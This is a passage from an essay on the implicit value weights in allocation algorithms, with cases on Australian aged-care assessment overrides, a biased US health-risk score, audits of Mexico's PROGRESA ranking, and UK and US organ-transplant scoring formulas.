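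Anderson made ten recommendations, including better explanations of how to appeal, stronger audits and a full review of the law and the rules behind the algorithm. He also recommended that the law let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" that recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

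### Where the reforms stand

Senator Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, had already introduced a bill in June 2026 to restore the override, according to HelloCare's *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule* (2026). The Greens and the independent senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, and the Senate voted for it, Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reported. To become law, the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where the government has a majority.

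In late November, a Senate committee examining Support at Home recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The recommendation was one of 19 in an interim report, and the committee wanted assessors to be able to intervene during the assessment, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

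The government prefers that the department handle exceptions. In July it announced that assessors would be able to refer decisions to the department if they believed them wrong, and on 16 October it announced a stronger review for certain cases. The Ombudsman doubted that the July procedure would be enough.

| Proposal | What it would do | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Override bill | Let assessors correct a result that understates need or priority | Senate had voted for it; not in force |
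| Review route | Let the department reconsider results in exceptional circumstances | Expected to start in January 2027 |
| Senate committee's interim report | Recommend an override at the point of assessment | Published; not binding on the government |
| Independent review | Examine how the system sets funding levels and priorities | Report due in the first half of 2027 |

A separate bill on disability insurance, also from 2026, deals with automating evaluative judgments more generally.

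### What an override would fix

An override would help most when an assessor knows something that the questionnaire doesn't capture. Suppose a woman with motor neurone disease can still walk and dress herself, but her assessor has seen how much she has declined in two months. If the algorithm scores only what she can do now, it will place her too low, and by the time she appeals she may need far more help. Australian assessors interview the person, so they may be as good at spotting a score that is too low as the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County were. A referral to the department would lose some of that advantage, because someone who has never met the woman would decide.

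The Senate's bill covers only results that are too low. This is humane, and few people would want an assessor to be able to cut a frail person's budget. But it also contains a value weight, because it lets assessors correct underfunding but not overfunding. Suppose the algorithm is right on average for 1,000 people at level 4, and assessors move 100 of them up to level 5. The extra cost is about $1.03 million a year, enough to fund another 34 people at level 4, who would have to wait if the total budget is fixed.

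On 30 June 2026, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages and over 106,000 were waiting for their approved level of help. A Senate committee argued in 2025 that rationing care this way is "fundamentally at odds" with a rights-based system (Parliament of Australia, *Concluding comments*). But as long as the government rations care, it has to choose between people. The $80,137 that pays for one person at level 8 would pay for seven people at level 1. The person at level 8 is much frailer, so she may deserve the money more than all seven, but whether she does depends on a welfare weight that no clinical assessment can provide.

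The Ombudsman's proposed test doesn't specify this weight either. An assessor can judge whether a result is clinically inappropriate by assessing the applicant. The other ground for an override, the older person's "best interests", sets no clear limit, because almost anyone would be better off with a larger budget. An assessor who took it literally would move almost everyone up a level, while one who considered the other people in the queue would have to set her own limit. Two applicants with the same needs could then get different levels, which is what the department wanted to prevent.

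It is unclear what is in short supply. An MP told Parliament that the government spent $1.4 billion less than planned in the last financial year, and the minister blamed providers for expanding too slowly. If he is right, care workers' hours are scarce, and an upward override may take hours from someone else without affecting the budget. But Ageing Australia, which represents providers, says they could have served 30,000 more people. If so, the government could have raised many people's levels or shortened the queue without taking care from anyone. An assessor can't tell from a home interview which account is right.

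The independent review could ask officials what standard of living each level should support, and how much longer other people should wait so that it can be funded. The government could then publish the answers as weights that people can dispute, as organ-allocation bodies sometimes do. Assessors would still need an override for the woman with motor neurone disease. They should also have to record whether they disagree with the algorithm's rating of a person's condition or with the amount of help it assigns for that condition. An assessor who thinks three showers a week are too few is probably objecting to the levels themselves rather than to one man's result.

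## Statistical audits that recover value weights from outcomes

An auditor with thousands of records can compare people who got the same score and check whether some are much worse off than others. An Australian assessor who thinks one man's care budget is too small can't tell from his case alone how the algorithm treats everyone else. If the auditor also knows how much each person gains from the help on offer, she can estimate the welfare weights implied by the ranking. Researchers have compared people with equal scores at an American hospital and estimated the weights behind a cash-transfer programme in Mexico.

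### Equal scores, unequal health

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra help to patients with complex needs. They choose these patients partly by risk scores from commercial software. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. Their data covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white at a large teaching hospital, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

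The software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were at or above the 97th percentile. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, enrolment depended on input from their doctors. Black patients with very high scores had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores.

The software's target variable, the cost of a patient's care, explains the gap. The health system used predicted cost as a stand-in for how ill a patient was, but hospitals and insurers spend an average of $1,801 a year less on equally ill Black patients, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade news site. More of the money spent on Black patients also went on things like emergency visits for complications of diabetes, so a Black patient with the same bill could be in worse health. Even a perfectly accurate prediction of cost would therefore have left the disparity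 in place.

If the number of chronic illnesses fairly measures need, the disparity implies a value weight: among patients with very high scores, an illness in a Black patient counted about 0.79 times as much as one in a white patient (1/1.263). This weight could arise without anyone at the hospital or the manufacturer wanting it or knowing about it, because it followed from the choice to predict cost. Using foster care as a target similarly shaped the child-welfare scores in Allegheny County.

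A doctor could not have found this weight in her own patients' files. She might think that a man with diabetes and heart failure deserved more than a middling score, but she would need to see many white patients with the same score to learn that they were generally healthier. Doctors using their discretion corrected only a small part of the disparity.

### Swapping patients and changing the target

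Of the patients whom the software automatically identified, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise this share to 46.5%. That figure seems to come from a simulation rather than from having the software predict illness. In the simulation, according to NIHCM, a health policy foundation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it. They stopped when the marginal patients, the last ones to get a place, were equally healthy in both groups.

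The simulation itself rests on the value judgment that two equally ill people have an equal claim to a place. Most people would accept this for a programme meant to help patients with complex needs. A hospital that ran the programme mainly to save money could defend predicting cost, but it would have to tell its patients that saving money was the goal.

Besides testing other targets themselves, the researchers took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data. Among nearly 3.7 million insured patients, it found 48,772 more chronic conditions in Black patients than in white patients with the same scores, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The manufacturer and the researchers then built a version that predicted a combination of cost and the number of active chronic conditions. By one measure, this version reduced the bias by 86%, according to the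 University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The new target still contains a value weight, because someone had to decide how much a predicted dollar counts relative to a predicted illness.

The study has since influenced how people check medical software. The researchers offered other organisations free help finding similar problems. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* uses the case as its example of a badly chosen target, and asks whether what a model predicts is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. But the evidence on harm to patients comes from one algorithm at one medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, and may not apply elsewhere. It is also unclear how many health systems have stopped using cost as the target. Such software remains common, and an insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial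 and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* said algorithms were part of "almost every aspect of our business", including care management.

### From need to benefit

The number of illnesses measures how much a patient needs help, but the sickest patient doesn't always gain the most from it. A nurse's weekly phone calls may do more for someone with poorly controlled diabetes than for someone with three illnesses that the calls can't improve. A welfare weight applies to a benefit, so an auditor who wants to recover it has to estimate how much each person gains.

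In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for recovering value weights from outcomes. In a simple example, suppose a programme would raise household A's welfare by 10 and household B's by 20, but the programme puts A first. This ranking makes sense only if 10 times A's welfare weight is greater than 20 times B's, so A's welfare weight must be more than twice B's.

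That gives a lower limit for the ratio but no upper limit. Now suppose another household of A's type, which would gain 12, ranks below a household of B's type that would gain 30. Then 12 times the weight on A's type must be less than 30 times the weight on B's, so the ratio is below 2.5. Together, the two comparisons place the ratio between 2 and 2.5. Thousands of comparisons could narrow it further, but a reviewer who sees one household at a time can't make any.

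A high rank is also poor evidence of favouritism. In the example, B gains twice as much as A, so it would have ranked ahead of A with any weight above half of A's.

### The formula

A real programme affects several outcomes, and an auditor has to combine them. The value of helping household *i* can be written as

ΔS_i = μ(x_i) × (Δv_i0 + Σ λ_j Δv_ij + C).

Here ΔS_i is the value the ranking implicitly places on helping household i. The list x_i contains the characteristics that may affect how much the household counts, such as its income, and μ(x_i) is the welfare weight for a household with those characteristics.

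The bracket describes what the help achieves. Δv_i0 is the household's gain in the main outcome, which in the Mexican case is consumption, the value of what it eats and uses. Each Δv_ij is the change in another outcome *j*, such as school days a child misses. Each λ_j is the value of one unit of that outcome relative to one unit of the main outcome, and it is negative for something bad. C is the value of giving the household the money regardless of what the money changes.

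Suppose λ is −0.08 for a missed school day and C is 0.16. If the programme raises one household's consumption by 0.15 and saves half a school day, its bracket comes to 0.15 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.35. Another household's bracket comes to 0.42. The first household should rank higher only if its welfare weight is more than 1.2 times the other's.

(Björkegren and colleagues use different letters and set C to 1 instead of giving consumption a weight of 1. This changes the units but not the ranking.)

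### Step one: who benefits

The Mexican government started the programme, PROGRESA, in 1997. It gave poor households an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time) if children attended school or the family saw a doctor regularly. Within poor villages, a poverty score ranked the households and determined which were eligible.

To learn who gained most, the researchers could use an experiment already built into the programme. Administrators had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to join in the summer of 1998 and left the other 186 out until 2000. The two groups had been alike beforehand, so later differences between them show what the programme did.

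Björkegren and colleagues fitted a regression that let the programme's effect vary with a household's characteristics. For example, if indigenous households consumed 30% more in the villages that joined first than in those that waited, and other households consumed 10% more (both numbers are invented), the regression would predict a larger gain for an indigenous household. The researchers estimated effects on consumption per person, sick days among children up to age five, and school days missed by children aged 6 to 16.

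On average, the programme raised consumption by 0.149 on a logarithmic scale, or about 16%. It reduced sick days by 0.165 per child and made almost no difference to school absences. The effects varied widely between households, and Indigenous status was linked to a larger gain in consumption.

### Step two: which weights fit the ranking

The researchers then looked for the weights that best explained how the poverty score had ranked 7,767 households with young and school-age children. No set of weights fits every pair of households, because rankings contain mistakes and officials may respond to things that nobody recorded. The method therefore treats the ranking as a series of picks with some random error. The programme picks one household from the whole list, then another from those that remain, and so on. At each pick, the chance of choosing household *i* is

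exp(ΔS_i) / Σ exp(ΔS),

where the sum covers every household still on the list. If only two remain, with values of 2 and 1, the one with the higher value has a 73% chance of going next. A computer tries different weights and keeps the ones that make the actual order most likely.

The method also assumes that some characteristics affect how much a household gains but not how much the household counts. Otherwise, the welfare weights alone could explain any ranking, and the auditor could not tell favouritism from efficiency. Björkegren and colleagues chose the detailed mix of ages and sexes in a household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. This mix helps to predict how much a family benefits, but officials are unlikely to have cared more about a child because of it. The auditor can then compare households that count equally but gain different amounts to see how strongly the ranking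 responds to gains.

To measure the uncertainty, the researchers repeated both steps many times, each time randomly varying how much each household counted. The resulting intervals account for errors in both the estimated benefits and the value weights.

### What the ranking implied

PROGRESA ranked indigenous households well above others with similar recorded characteristics. If every household had gained the same amount, this ranking would have implied a welfare weight about 83% higher for indigenous households (0.606 on the paper's logarithmic scale). But indigenous households gained more, and once the researchers accounted for this, the implied weight was about 16% lower than for other households (−0.174).

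The table converts the main estimates to percentages. It includes the revised poverty score that the government adopted when it expanded the programme in 2003, and the views of 429 Mexican residents surveyed in 2023.

| Characteristic of the household | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 16% lower | 6% higher | 7% higher |
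| Income twice as high | 12% lower | 5% lower | 5% lower |
| One more member | 11% higher | 9% higher | 2% higher |
| Head finished middle school | 52% lower | 34% lower | 6% lower |

The survey asked people to choose between households that would receive different amounts, to find the point at which they switched from one household to the other. Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' weights as similar to those of the original policy. The directions mostly match, since both favour poorer, larger and less educated households, but the sizes are less alike, especially for education. The comparison is also between a ranking from the 1990s and opinions from 2023, and the residents' weights on income and household size are too uncertain to rule out zero.

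Indigenous households are the main exception. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026), a summary for a general audience, points out that residents favoured these households while the 1999 score gave them no extra weight. Critics who looked only at the ranking might have accused the programme of ethnic favouritism, and they would probably have been wrong.

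It is less certain that the programme gave less weight to indigenous households than to others. The interval around the main estimate runs from 4% to 20% lower. But the implied weight became positive when the researchers measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both cases, it was still smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking would suggest. Larger gains therefore appear to explain much, and perhaps all, of the priority for indigenous households.

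### What counted as a good result

PROGRESA's documents emphasised poor children's health and schooling as well as poverty. Yet on these estimates, children's health and schooling made up less than 1% of the average value of helping a household. About 45% came from higher consumption and the other 55% from C, the value of giving the money at all. C was worth as much as raising consumption by about 23 pesos per person per month, while the average transfer was about 34 pesos per person.

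For outcomes that families choose, the method measures only the difference between the value implied by the policy and the value the household itself places on the outcome. Parents decide how to use the transfer, and they presumably spend it where they think it does most good. If officials and parents agree about the value of a day at school, officials have no reason to favour a family because it spends the money on schooling instead of something else. A weight near zero may reflect this kind of agreement, so it doesn't show that officials didn't care whether children were ill.

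The large weight on consumption suggests that the policy valued consumption more than the households did, which economists would call paternalism. The researchers suggest that officials may have worried that parents spent too little on their children, and so favoured families that would spend the money rather than save it. The residents surveyed also supported some paternalism, particularly for children's health.

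An official can also run the method in reverse, choosing the weights and then calculating which households would receive the transfer and what would happen on average. The table shows some of the researchers' predictions, with the number of households held constant.

| Weights used for the ranking | Typical monthly consumption per person | School days missed per child | Sick days per child |
|---|---|---|---|
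| Actual 1999 score | 122 pesos | 0.169 | 0.645 |
| Residents' stated weights | 124 pesos | 0.162 | 0.634 |
| Every household counts equally | 124 pesos | 0.169 | 0.649 |
| Only schooling counts | 121 pesos | 0.146 | 0.641 |
| Only health counts | 121 pesos | 0.172 | 0.600 |

Changing the value weights has little effect on the averages but can greatly change who gets the money. If every household counted equally, the ranking would give indigenous households far more priority than the actual score did. If only schooling counted, it would favour smaller and richer households, since the programme reduced their children's absences more. Favouring richer applicants would be hard to defend in an anti-poverty programme, even if it improved school attendance.

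### Choices the auditor makes

An audit of value weights depends partly on the auditor's own value judgments. She decides which outcomes count, and the basic method assumes that anything she leaves out either didn't change or didn't matter. When Björkegren and colleagues left out consumption, their estimates came close to the raw ranking, in which indigenous households seem strongly favoured. An auditor who thought that PROGRESA existed only to improve schooling and health could therefore have used the same records to support the charge of favouritism.

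Even the unit used to measure gains can affect the inferred weights. Suppose two people live on 100 and 200 pesos a month, and the programme would give each of them 30 more. Measured in pesos, their gains are equal, so ranking the poorer person first implies a higher welfare weight for her. On a logarithmic scale, her gain is 0.26 and the other person's is 0.14. The same ranking is then consistent with equal weights, or even with a weight for her that is only a little over half the other person's. The logarithmic scale already builds in the assumption that a peso does more good for someone who has less. The researchers had reason to use this scale, because it fits studies of Mexicans' self-reported satisfaction reasonably well. But the choice of scale helps explain why the sign of the indigenous weight can change.

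The auditor also decides which characteristics may affect the welfare weights. If officials favour an ethnic group whose members tend to be poor, and she leaves ethnicity out, she may conclude that officials favour the poor. Including every available characteristic doesn't fully solve the problem, because when two nearly always occur together, it is hard to tell which one affected the weights.

Officials may care about things that are not in the records. For example, they might want to help the neediest families and use low food spending as a sign of need. If the programme happens to raise food spending most in those families, an auditor could conclude that officials valued food when they valued need. A similar confusion could have contributed to PROGRESA's large weight on consumption.

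Another difficulty is that a transfer may help people outside the household that receives it. PROGRESA families shared some of the money with neighbours through gifts and loans. If one kind of household shares more than another, ranking it higher could be a sensible way to help the whole village, but the audit would count this as favouritism. The experiment showed that families shared, but not which kind of household shared most.

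### The data an audit needs

Most of the systems in the earlier cases have no experiment like PROGRESA's. An auditor could use the British benefits department's random reviews to find out how often it pays different kinds of claimant the wrong amount, but she would still need to find out how much harm a review does to each kind. In Australia, she could compare older people just above and just below the cut-off for a funding level, but that would only show what extra care does for people near the cut-off. The budgets also differ widely between levels, whereas almost every PROGRESA household in the study would have cost the same to help. An auditor can test a language model on invented applicants to see which ones it favours, but this doesn't measure how much real applicants gain.

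Researchers can sometimes estimate benefits without an experiment by comparing people who got help with similar people who did not. This is riskier because caseworkers may have chosen the people most likely to succeed, and the auditor would then credit the programme with results those people would have achieved anyway.

The records are also often hard to get. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people would reoffend and the other whether they had health insurance. The auditor only had to compare results between groups, which is much simpler than recovering welfare weights. Even so, common privacy protections, such as removing details from individual records, could make the comparison unreliable. An auditor could therefore miss a real disparity even when an agency provides such data in good faith.

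In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should at least be able to give a system cases of their choice and see the results. An auditor could then reconstruct how a score ranks people without seeing the code, but would need other data to learn what happened to those people afterwards. For PROGRESA, the rankings, the household surveys and the experiment were all available to outside researchers, which is unusual.

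Björkegren and colleagues hope that campaigners can use the method without an agency's permission. Their example is a local charity that audits a proposed plan for distributing vaccines and takes the results to a public hearing. This seems feasible if the plan is public and a clinical trial has shown how well the vaccine works for different groups. Auditing a confidential score for benefit claims would be much harder.

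### Weights that nobody intended

An implied weight describes a ranking and may not match what any official intended. PROGRESA's poverty score shows how this can happen. Its designers first classified households as poor or not poor by income per person. They then predicted which households were poor using discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of characteristics that best separates two groups. Indigenous language was one of many characteristics in the score, along with others such as occupation and housing materials. Finally, village meetings reviewed the lists and changed the classification of a few households.

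Nobody in this process had to decide how much a gain for an indigenous family should count. The designers were trying to identify poor families, and the experiment that measured who gained most came later. An official who believed that all families would gain equally could have approved the score because she wanted to give indigenous families extra priority. The score would still have implied a lower welfare weight for them once the true gains were known.

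The 2003 revision may also have changed a weight by accident. The government altered the score to give more priority to older and smaller households, and the implied weight on indigenous households rose from 16% below that of others to 6% above it. An audit can't show whether anyone intended this. Officials' papers might, as the ministry's internal documents did in Poland.

The method is perhaps most useful before a policy takes effect, when officials can still change the ranking easily. Once a pilot has shown who benefits, they can calculate the weights that a draft score implies and compare them with what they intended. They would need to see how the weights change under different assumptions, including whether consumption is counted in pesos or logarithms, because an official who saw only the 16% figure might correct a bias that wasn't there.

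## Organ transplants: an overlooked time limit and a published set of weights

Researchers had to work out PROGRESA's weights from the order in which it ranked families. Organisations that allocate donated organs write their formulas down first, which ought to make the weights easier to find. But the formula the United Kingdom adopted for livers in 2018 contains a time limit that puts young adults at a disadvantage, and the formula stayed in use for years after a patient group pointed this out. Since 2023, the United States has ranked people waiting for lungs with a formula that gives each goal a published number of points.

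### Counting five years

Before 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, then introduced a scheme that compares patients across the whole country. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

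When a liver becomes available, a computer gives each compatible adult a Transplant Benefit Score (TBS):

TBS = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

NHS Blood and Transplant defines both terms to count only the next five years. Each term can be calculated by adding up the person's chance of being alive on each day of that period, so neither can exceed about 1,826 days. The person with the highest score gets the offer, and if their doctors decline it, the offer passes to the next person.

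The time limit works as a value weight. A day of life within the five years counts fully, and a day after that counts for nothing. The developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available and data for longer periods were not, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

Two invented patients show the effect.

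| | Anna, aged 30 | Brian, aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Years alive out of the next five, with a transplant | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| Years alive out of the next five, without one | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| **Transplant Benefit Score, in years** | **1.5** | **3.4** |
| Remaining years of life, with a transplant | 40 | 12 |
| Remaining years of life, without one | 4 | 1 |
| **Gain over a lifetime, in years** | **36** | **11** |

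Brian gets the liver, although Anna would gain more than three times as many years from it. Her extra decades fall outside the five-year limit, and her score is lower because she could survive for a while without a transplant.

Anna should not necessarily have had this liver, because the lifetime figures compare a transplant now with no transplant ever, and she may get another chance. Suppose she has an 85% chance of a later transplant that would do her as much good, while Brian has only a 30% chance. Anna would lose an expected 5.4 years (15% of 36) if Brian got the liver, and Brian would lose 7.7 (70% of 11) if Anna got it. Brian should therefore go first even if every year of life counts equally. But if Anna's chance of a later transplant is below about 79%, she should go first. The TBS doesn't make this calculation, and a young person's chance of a later transplant may be much lower than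 it seems when she joins the list if older patients keep overtaking her.

### Who noticed

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group told officials that the cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger people. It added that a long wait could deprive them of a career or a family. Narayanan and colleagues say it is unclear why the developers did not act on this. The developers' 2024 paper discussed the cap as a limitation but still did not mention its effect on the young.

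The problem became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. She had found out by accident that a score would determine her place in the queue. When she asked the National Health Service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She later found a web calculator made by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and used it to see how younger people scored. The liver specialist Palak Trivedi told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, however ill they were.

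NHS Blood and Transplant replied that Trivedi's claim was wrong. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because they had the highest score in the country, and another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures refute the claim as he put it, but they don't show that young people had a fair chance, because they leave out how many were waiting and for how long. TechInformed, a trade news site, cited a BBC report that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

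The best evidence comes from a 2024 modelling study that compared the algorithm's typical predictions for older and younger patients. Seven patient groups quoted the study in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). (PSC is primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that often affects young adults.)

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
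| Predicted survival without one | 263 days | 861 days |
| Difference | 1,336 days | 712 days |

The two groups have almost the same predicted survival with a transplant, so nearly all of the gap between their scores comes from their predicted survival without one. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85% of recipients live for at least five years, so most people's expected survival with a transplant is close to the maximum. As a result, the scheme mostly measures urgency, although it was meant to measure benefit.

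Giving priority to urgent patients can be reasonable, but the study found some results that are hard to defend on that ground. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer even though their liver disease was too mild to meet the usual minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high. The American and Eurotransplant schemes that the researchers examined did not prioritise people by age in this way.

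The change shifted livers from younger to older patients after 2018, and death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages. Someone who thinks everyone should face the same risk of dying while they wait could welcome this. Equalizing that risk is a different aim from getting the most years of life out of each liver, and officials had told the public that the scheme was expected to deliver more life-years.

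### Cancer as an advantage

Patients with liver cancer had a separate problem. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, simulated patients with chronic liver disease and then added cancer to their records. This made them less likely to be offered a liver, because the model predicted better survival without a transplant for patients with cancer. By the researchers' measure, a small tumour roughly doubled that predicted survival.

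In the scheme's first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. They were 58% more likely than other patients to die or become too ill while on the list, with an uncertainty range of 22% to 106%.

Narayanan and colleagues suggest this happened because the scheme used separate models for people with and without cancer, each built from a different set of patients. The cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. A statistician could read every number in both models without seeing the mistake, which appears only when both models score the same person.

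*National Liver Offering Scheme*, NHS Blood and Transplant's paper on updating the models, reports that the service's own monitoring committee had also raised concerns about how few offers cancer patients were getting. The service revised the estimates behind the score in October 2022, but the patient groups were still asking in their April 2025 statement whether the revision had worked.

The cancer problem was a mistaken prediction, so people could agree to correct it without changing their values. The time limit is harder to correct. Longer records would show how many years a 30-year-old gains, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give her thirtieth year after the operation compared with Brian's third.

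### What surgeons could change

A surgeon can decline a liver that seems wrong for the patient named in the offer, and this happens often. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that one patient received 34 offers in the scheme's first seven and a half years. However, the surgeon can't accept the liver and give it to another of her patients whom she considers more deserving. Narayanan and colleagues report that doctors had no power to override the score and patients had no way to appeal against it. Clinicians could ask a national panel to admit someone who didn't meet the criteria for joining the list, but admission is a separate matter from the person's rank on it.

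Centres supply the medical details from which the computer calculates the score, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* requires them to keep these details current. A doctor who promptly reports that a patient has got worse may therefore raise his score, but she can't use the form to say that he is 28 and has small children.

Surgeons had much more freedom with some livers. The score applies to livers from brain-dead donors. When a donor dies because the heart has stopped, the service still offers the liver to a centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. These donors supplied 1,699 of the 6,623 transplants in the scheme's first 90 months, or about a quarter. PSC Support's *NLOS*, the charity's response to an official review, calls this arrangement a lifeline for some people with PSC, because it has let clinicians make up for part of their disadvantage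 under the score. The doctors' discretion partly offset an unstated weight, but how much it helped any one patient depended on where the patient was listed and what his doctors thought.

For a few months in 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, surgeons had similar freedom with the other livers. Centres could give an offered liver to any clinically urgent patient, not only the named one. Named offers resumed that July.

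The scheme sets one explicit weight, for people who need a transplant although their liver disease is unlikely to kill them soon. One such patient described an itch so severe that she could barely sleep. Survival predictions would rank these people near the bottom, so the scheme puts many of them in a separate queue and randomly sends it 10% of the livers that reach this stage. That share is close to the 8% of new adult patients who have these conditions. An official who thinks severe suffering deserves more can argue for 12% or 15%, but there is no comparable figure for years of life after the fifth.

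### The review and its remedy

The scheme's overall record doesn't show whether it was an improvement. In the years before 2018, 10–11% of patients died or became too ill within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. The move from regional to national offers happened at the same time, as did the pandemic, so differences in the figures can't be attributed to the score alone.

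A committee completed a review of the scheme in 2025. PSC Support's response, which refers to a draft from that September, describes several recommendations:

- base the score on need, including quality of life where doctors can measure it
- stop using age as an unadjusted variable
- let patients appeal against their priority
- give patients and doctors a tool to calculate scores.

These recommendations would remove much of the penalty for being young, but not by giving more emphasis to the years gained after the fifth, as the patient groups had asked officials to consider. A score based on need would still give Anna no credit for those years. It would rank her level with Brian if their illnesses were equally severe, and below him if his was worse. Removing age would also make the model underestimate the danger to older people if they do die sooner from the same liver disease.

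Counting every year of life would also be disputed, because a 30-year-old and a 62-year-old can reasonably disagree about whether a liver should go to whoever would live longest with it. According to Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, a 2008 proposal for redesigning the American kidney rules would have maximised the years gained by favouring younger recipients across the board. The rules that officials eventually adopted did not go that far.

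Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that by December 2025 the work to replace the formula was moving into implementation under Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford. Rowe was one of the researchers who had exposed the formula's cancer error.

Most of the people who formally advise on such changes are doctors. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* gave one vote to each liver centre and one to a representative for children, but none to patients. Manas's bulletin says that the advisory groups have since recruited patient partners and now need them present for a quorum. PSC Support, citing the review, says that some agreed changes had still waited more than five years to be implemented.

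### One hundred points for lungs

The American lung formula came from a committee of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the country's allocation rules. The older formula used survival over one year, both on the waiting list and after a transplant, according to OPTN's *Updated Cohort for Calculation of the Lung Allocation Score (LAS)* (2020). OPTN (2021) proposed replacing it with a single Composite Allocation Score based on nine factors. The new score would still use one-year survival on the waiting list, but would use five-year survival after a transplant.

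The policy took effect in March 2023 with a maximum of 100 points.

| Goal | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | Low expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | High expected survival over the following five years | 25 |
| Biological disadvantage | Blood type (5), an immune system that would reject many donors' organs (5), unusual height (5) | 15 |
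| Patient access | Being under 18 (20), having been a living organ donor (5) | 25 |
| Placement | Ease of travel (5), closeness to the donor (5) | 10 |

Suppose two adults, Carla and David, are waiting for the same lungs and differ only in urgency, likely survival and location. Carla gets 60% of the available points for urgency, 40% for survival and 40% for location. David gets 20%, 80% and 70%.

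| | Carla | David |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (25) | 15 | 5 |
| Survival after transplant (25) | 10 | 20 |
| Placement (10) | 4 | 7 |
| **Total** | **29** | **32** |

David gets the offer. Without placement points, he and Carla would tie at 25, so he wins because he is easier to reach. Carla's doctor can see this and say exactly which weights she would change. If urgency had 30 points and survival had 20, Carla would lead 30 to 29. A British doctor who thought the liver score neglected the young had no such weight to dispute.

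The network also gives a 17-year-old 20 points for being young, equal to four-fifths of the urgency scale. A patient who turns 18 loses all 20, and one who joins the list as an adult gets none. Because the points are published, people who object to this sharp cutoff can see where it is.

Narayanan and colleagues argue that automation favours utilitarian aims, such as saving the most years of life, because other moral considerations are hard to quantify. They doubt that any committee would want to set a penalty for patients who drank. The lung score is a partial counterexample because it gives five points to people who once donated an organ. These points reward a past sacrifice, which doesn't make the new lungs do more good. A committee may find it easier to agree on rewarding generosity than on punishing drinking.

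### From paired questions to weights

To help choose the weights, the network asked patients, transplant professionals and other members of the public to compare the goals two at a time and say which mattered more and by how much. This method, called the analytic hierarchy process, calculates percentages from the answers.

Suppose someone considers urgency twice as important as survival after transplant, and survival three times as important as placement. To be consistent, she should consider urgency six times as important as placement. Her weights are then in the ratio 6:3:1, or 60%, 30% and 10%.

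People are seldom so consistent. If she says that urgency is only four times as important as placement, her three answers conflict. One common solution is to take the geometric mean of each goal's comparisons, counting a goal as equal to itself:

- urgency: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00
- survival: (½ × 1 × 3)^(1/3) ≈ 1.14
- placement: (¼ × ⅓ × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.44

Dividing each by their sum gives about 56%, 32% and 12%. The method finds a compromise between her answers and can also show her where they conflict. Unlike Lindblom's administrators, the participants compare abstract goals instead of concrete policies.

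The lung committee treated the participants' answers only as advice when it drew up its proposal, which the network's board approved in December 2021. This division of work was sensible because a survey can show what people value, but someone has to answer for the result. The committee could also check how a set of weights would affect actual waiting lists before recommending them.

The answers also depend on how the organisers divide up the goals. A person who rates all five goals in the lung score equally gives biological disadvantage 20% of the weight. If the organisers split that goal into blood type, immune sensitivity and height, there are seven goals in all. If she again rates them equally, biological disadvantage gets three-sevenths of the weight, or 43%, even though her views on blood type, immune sensitivity and height may not have changed.

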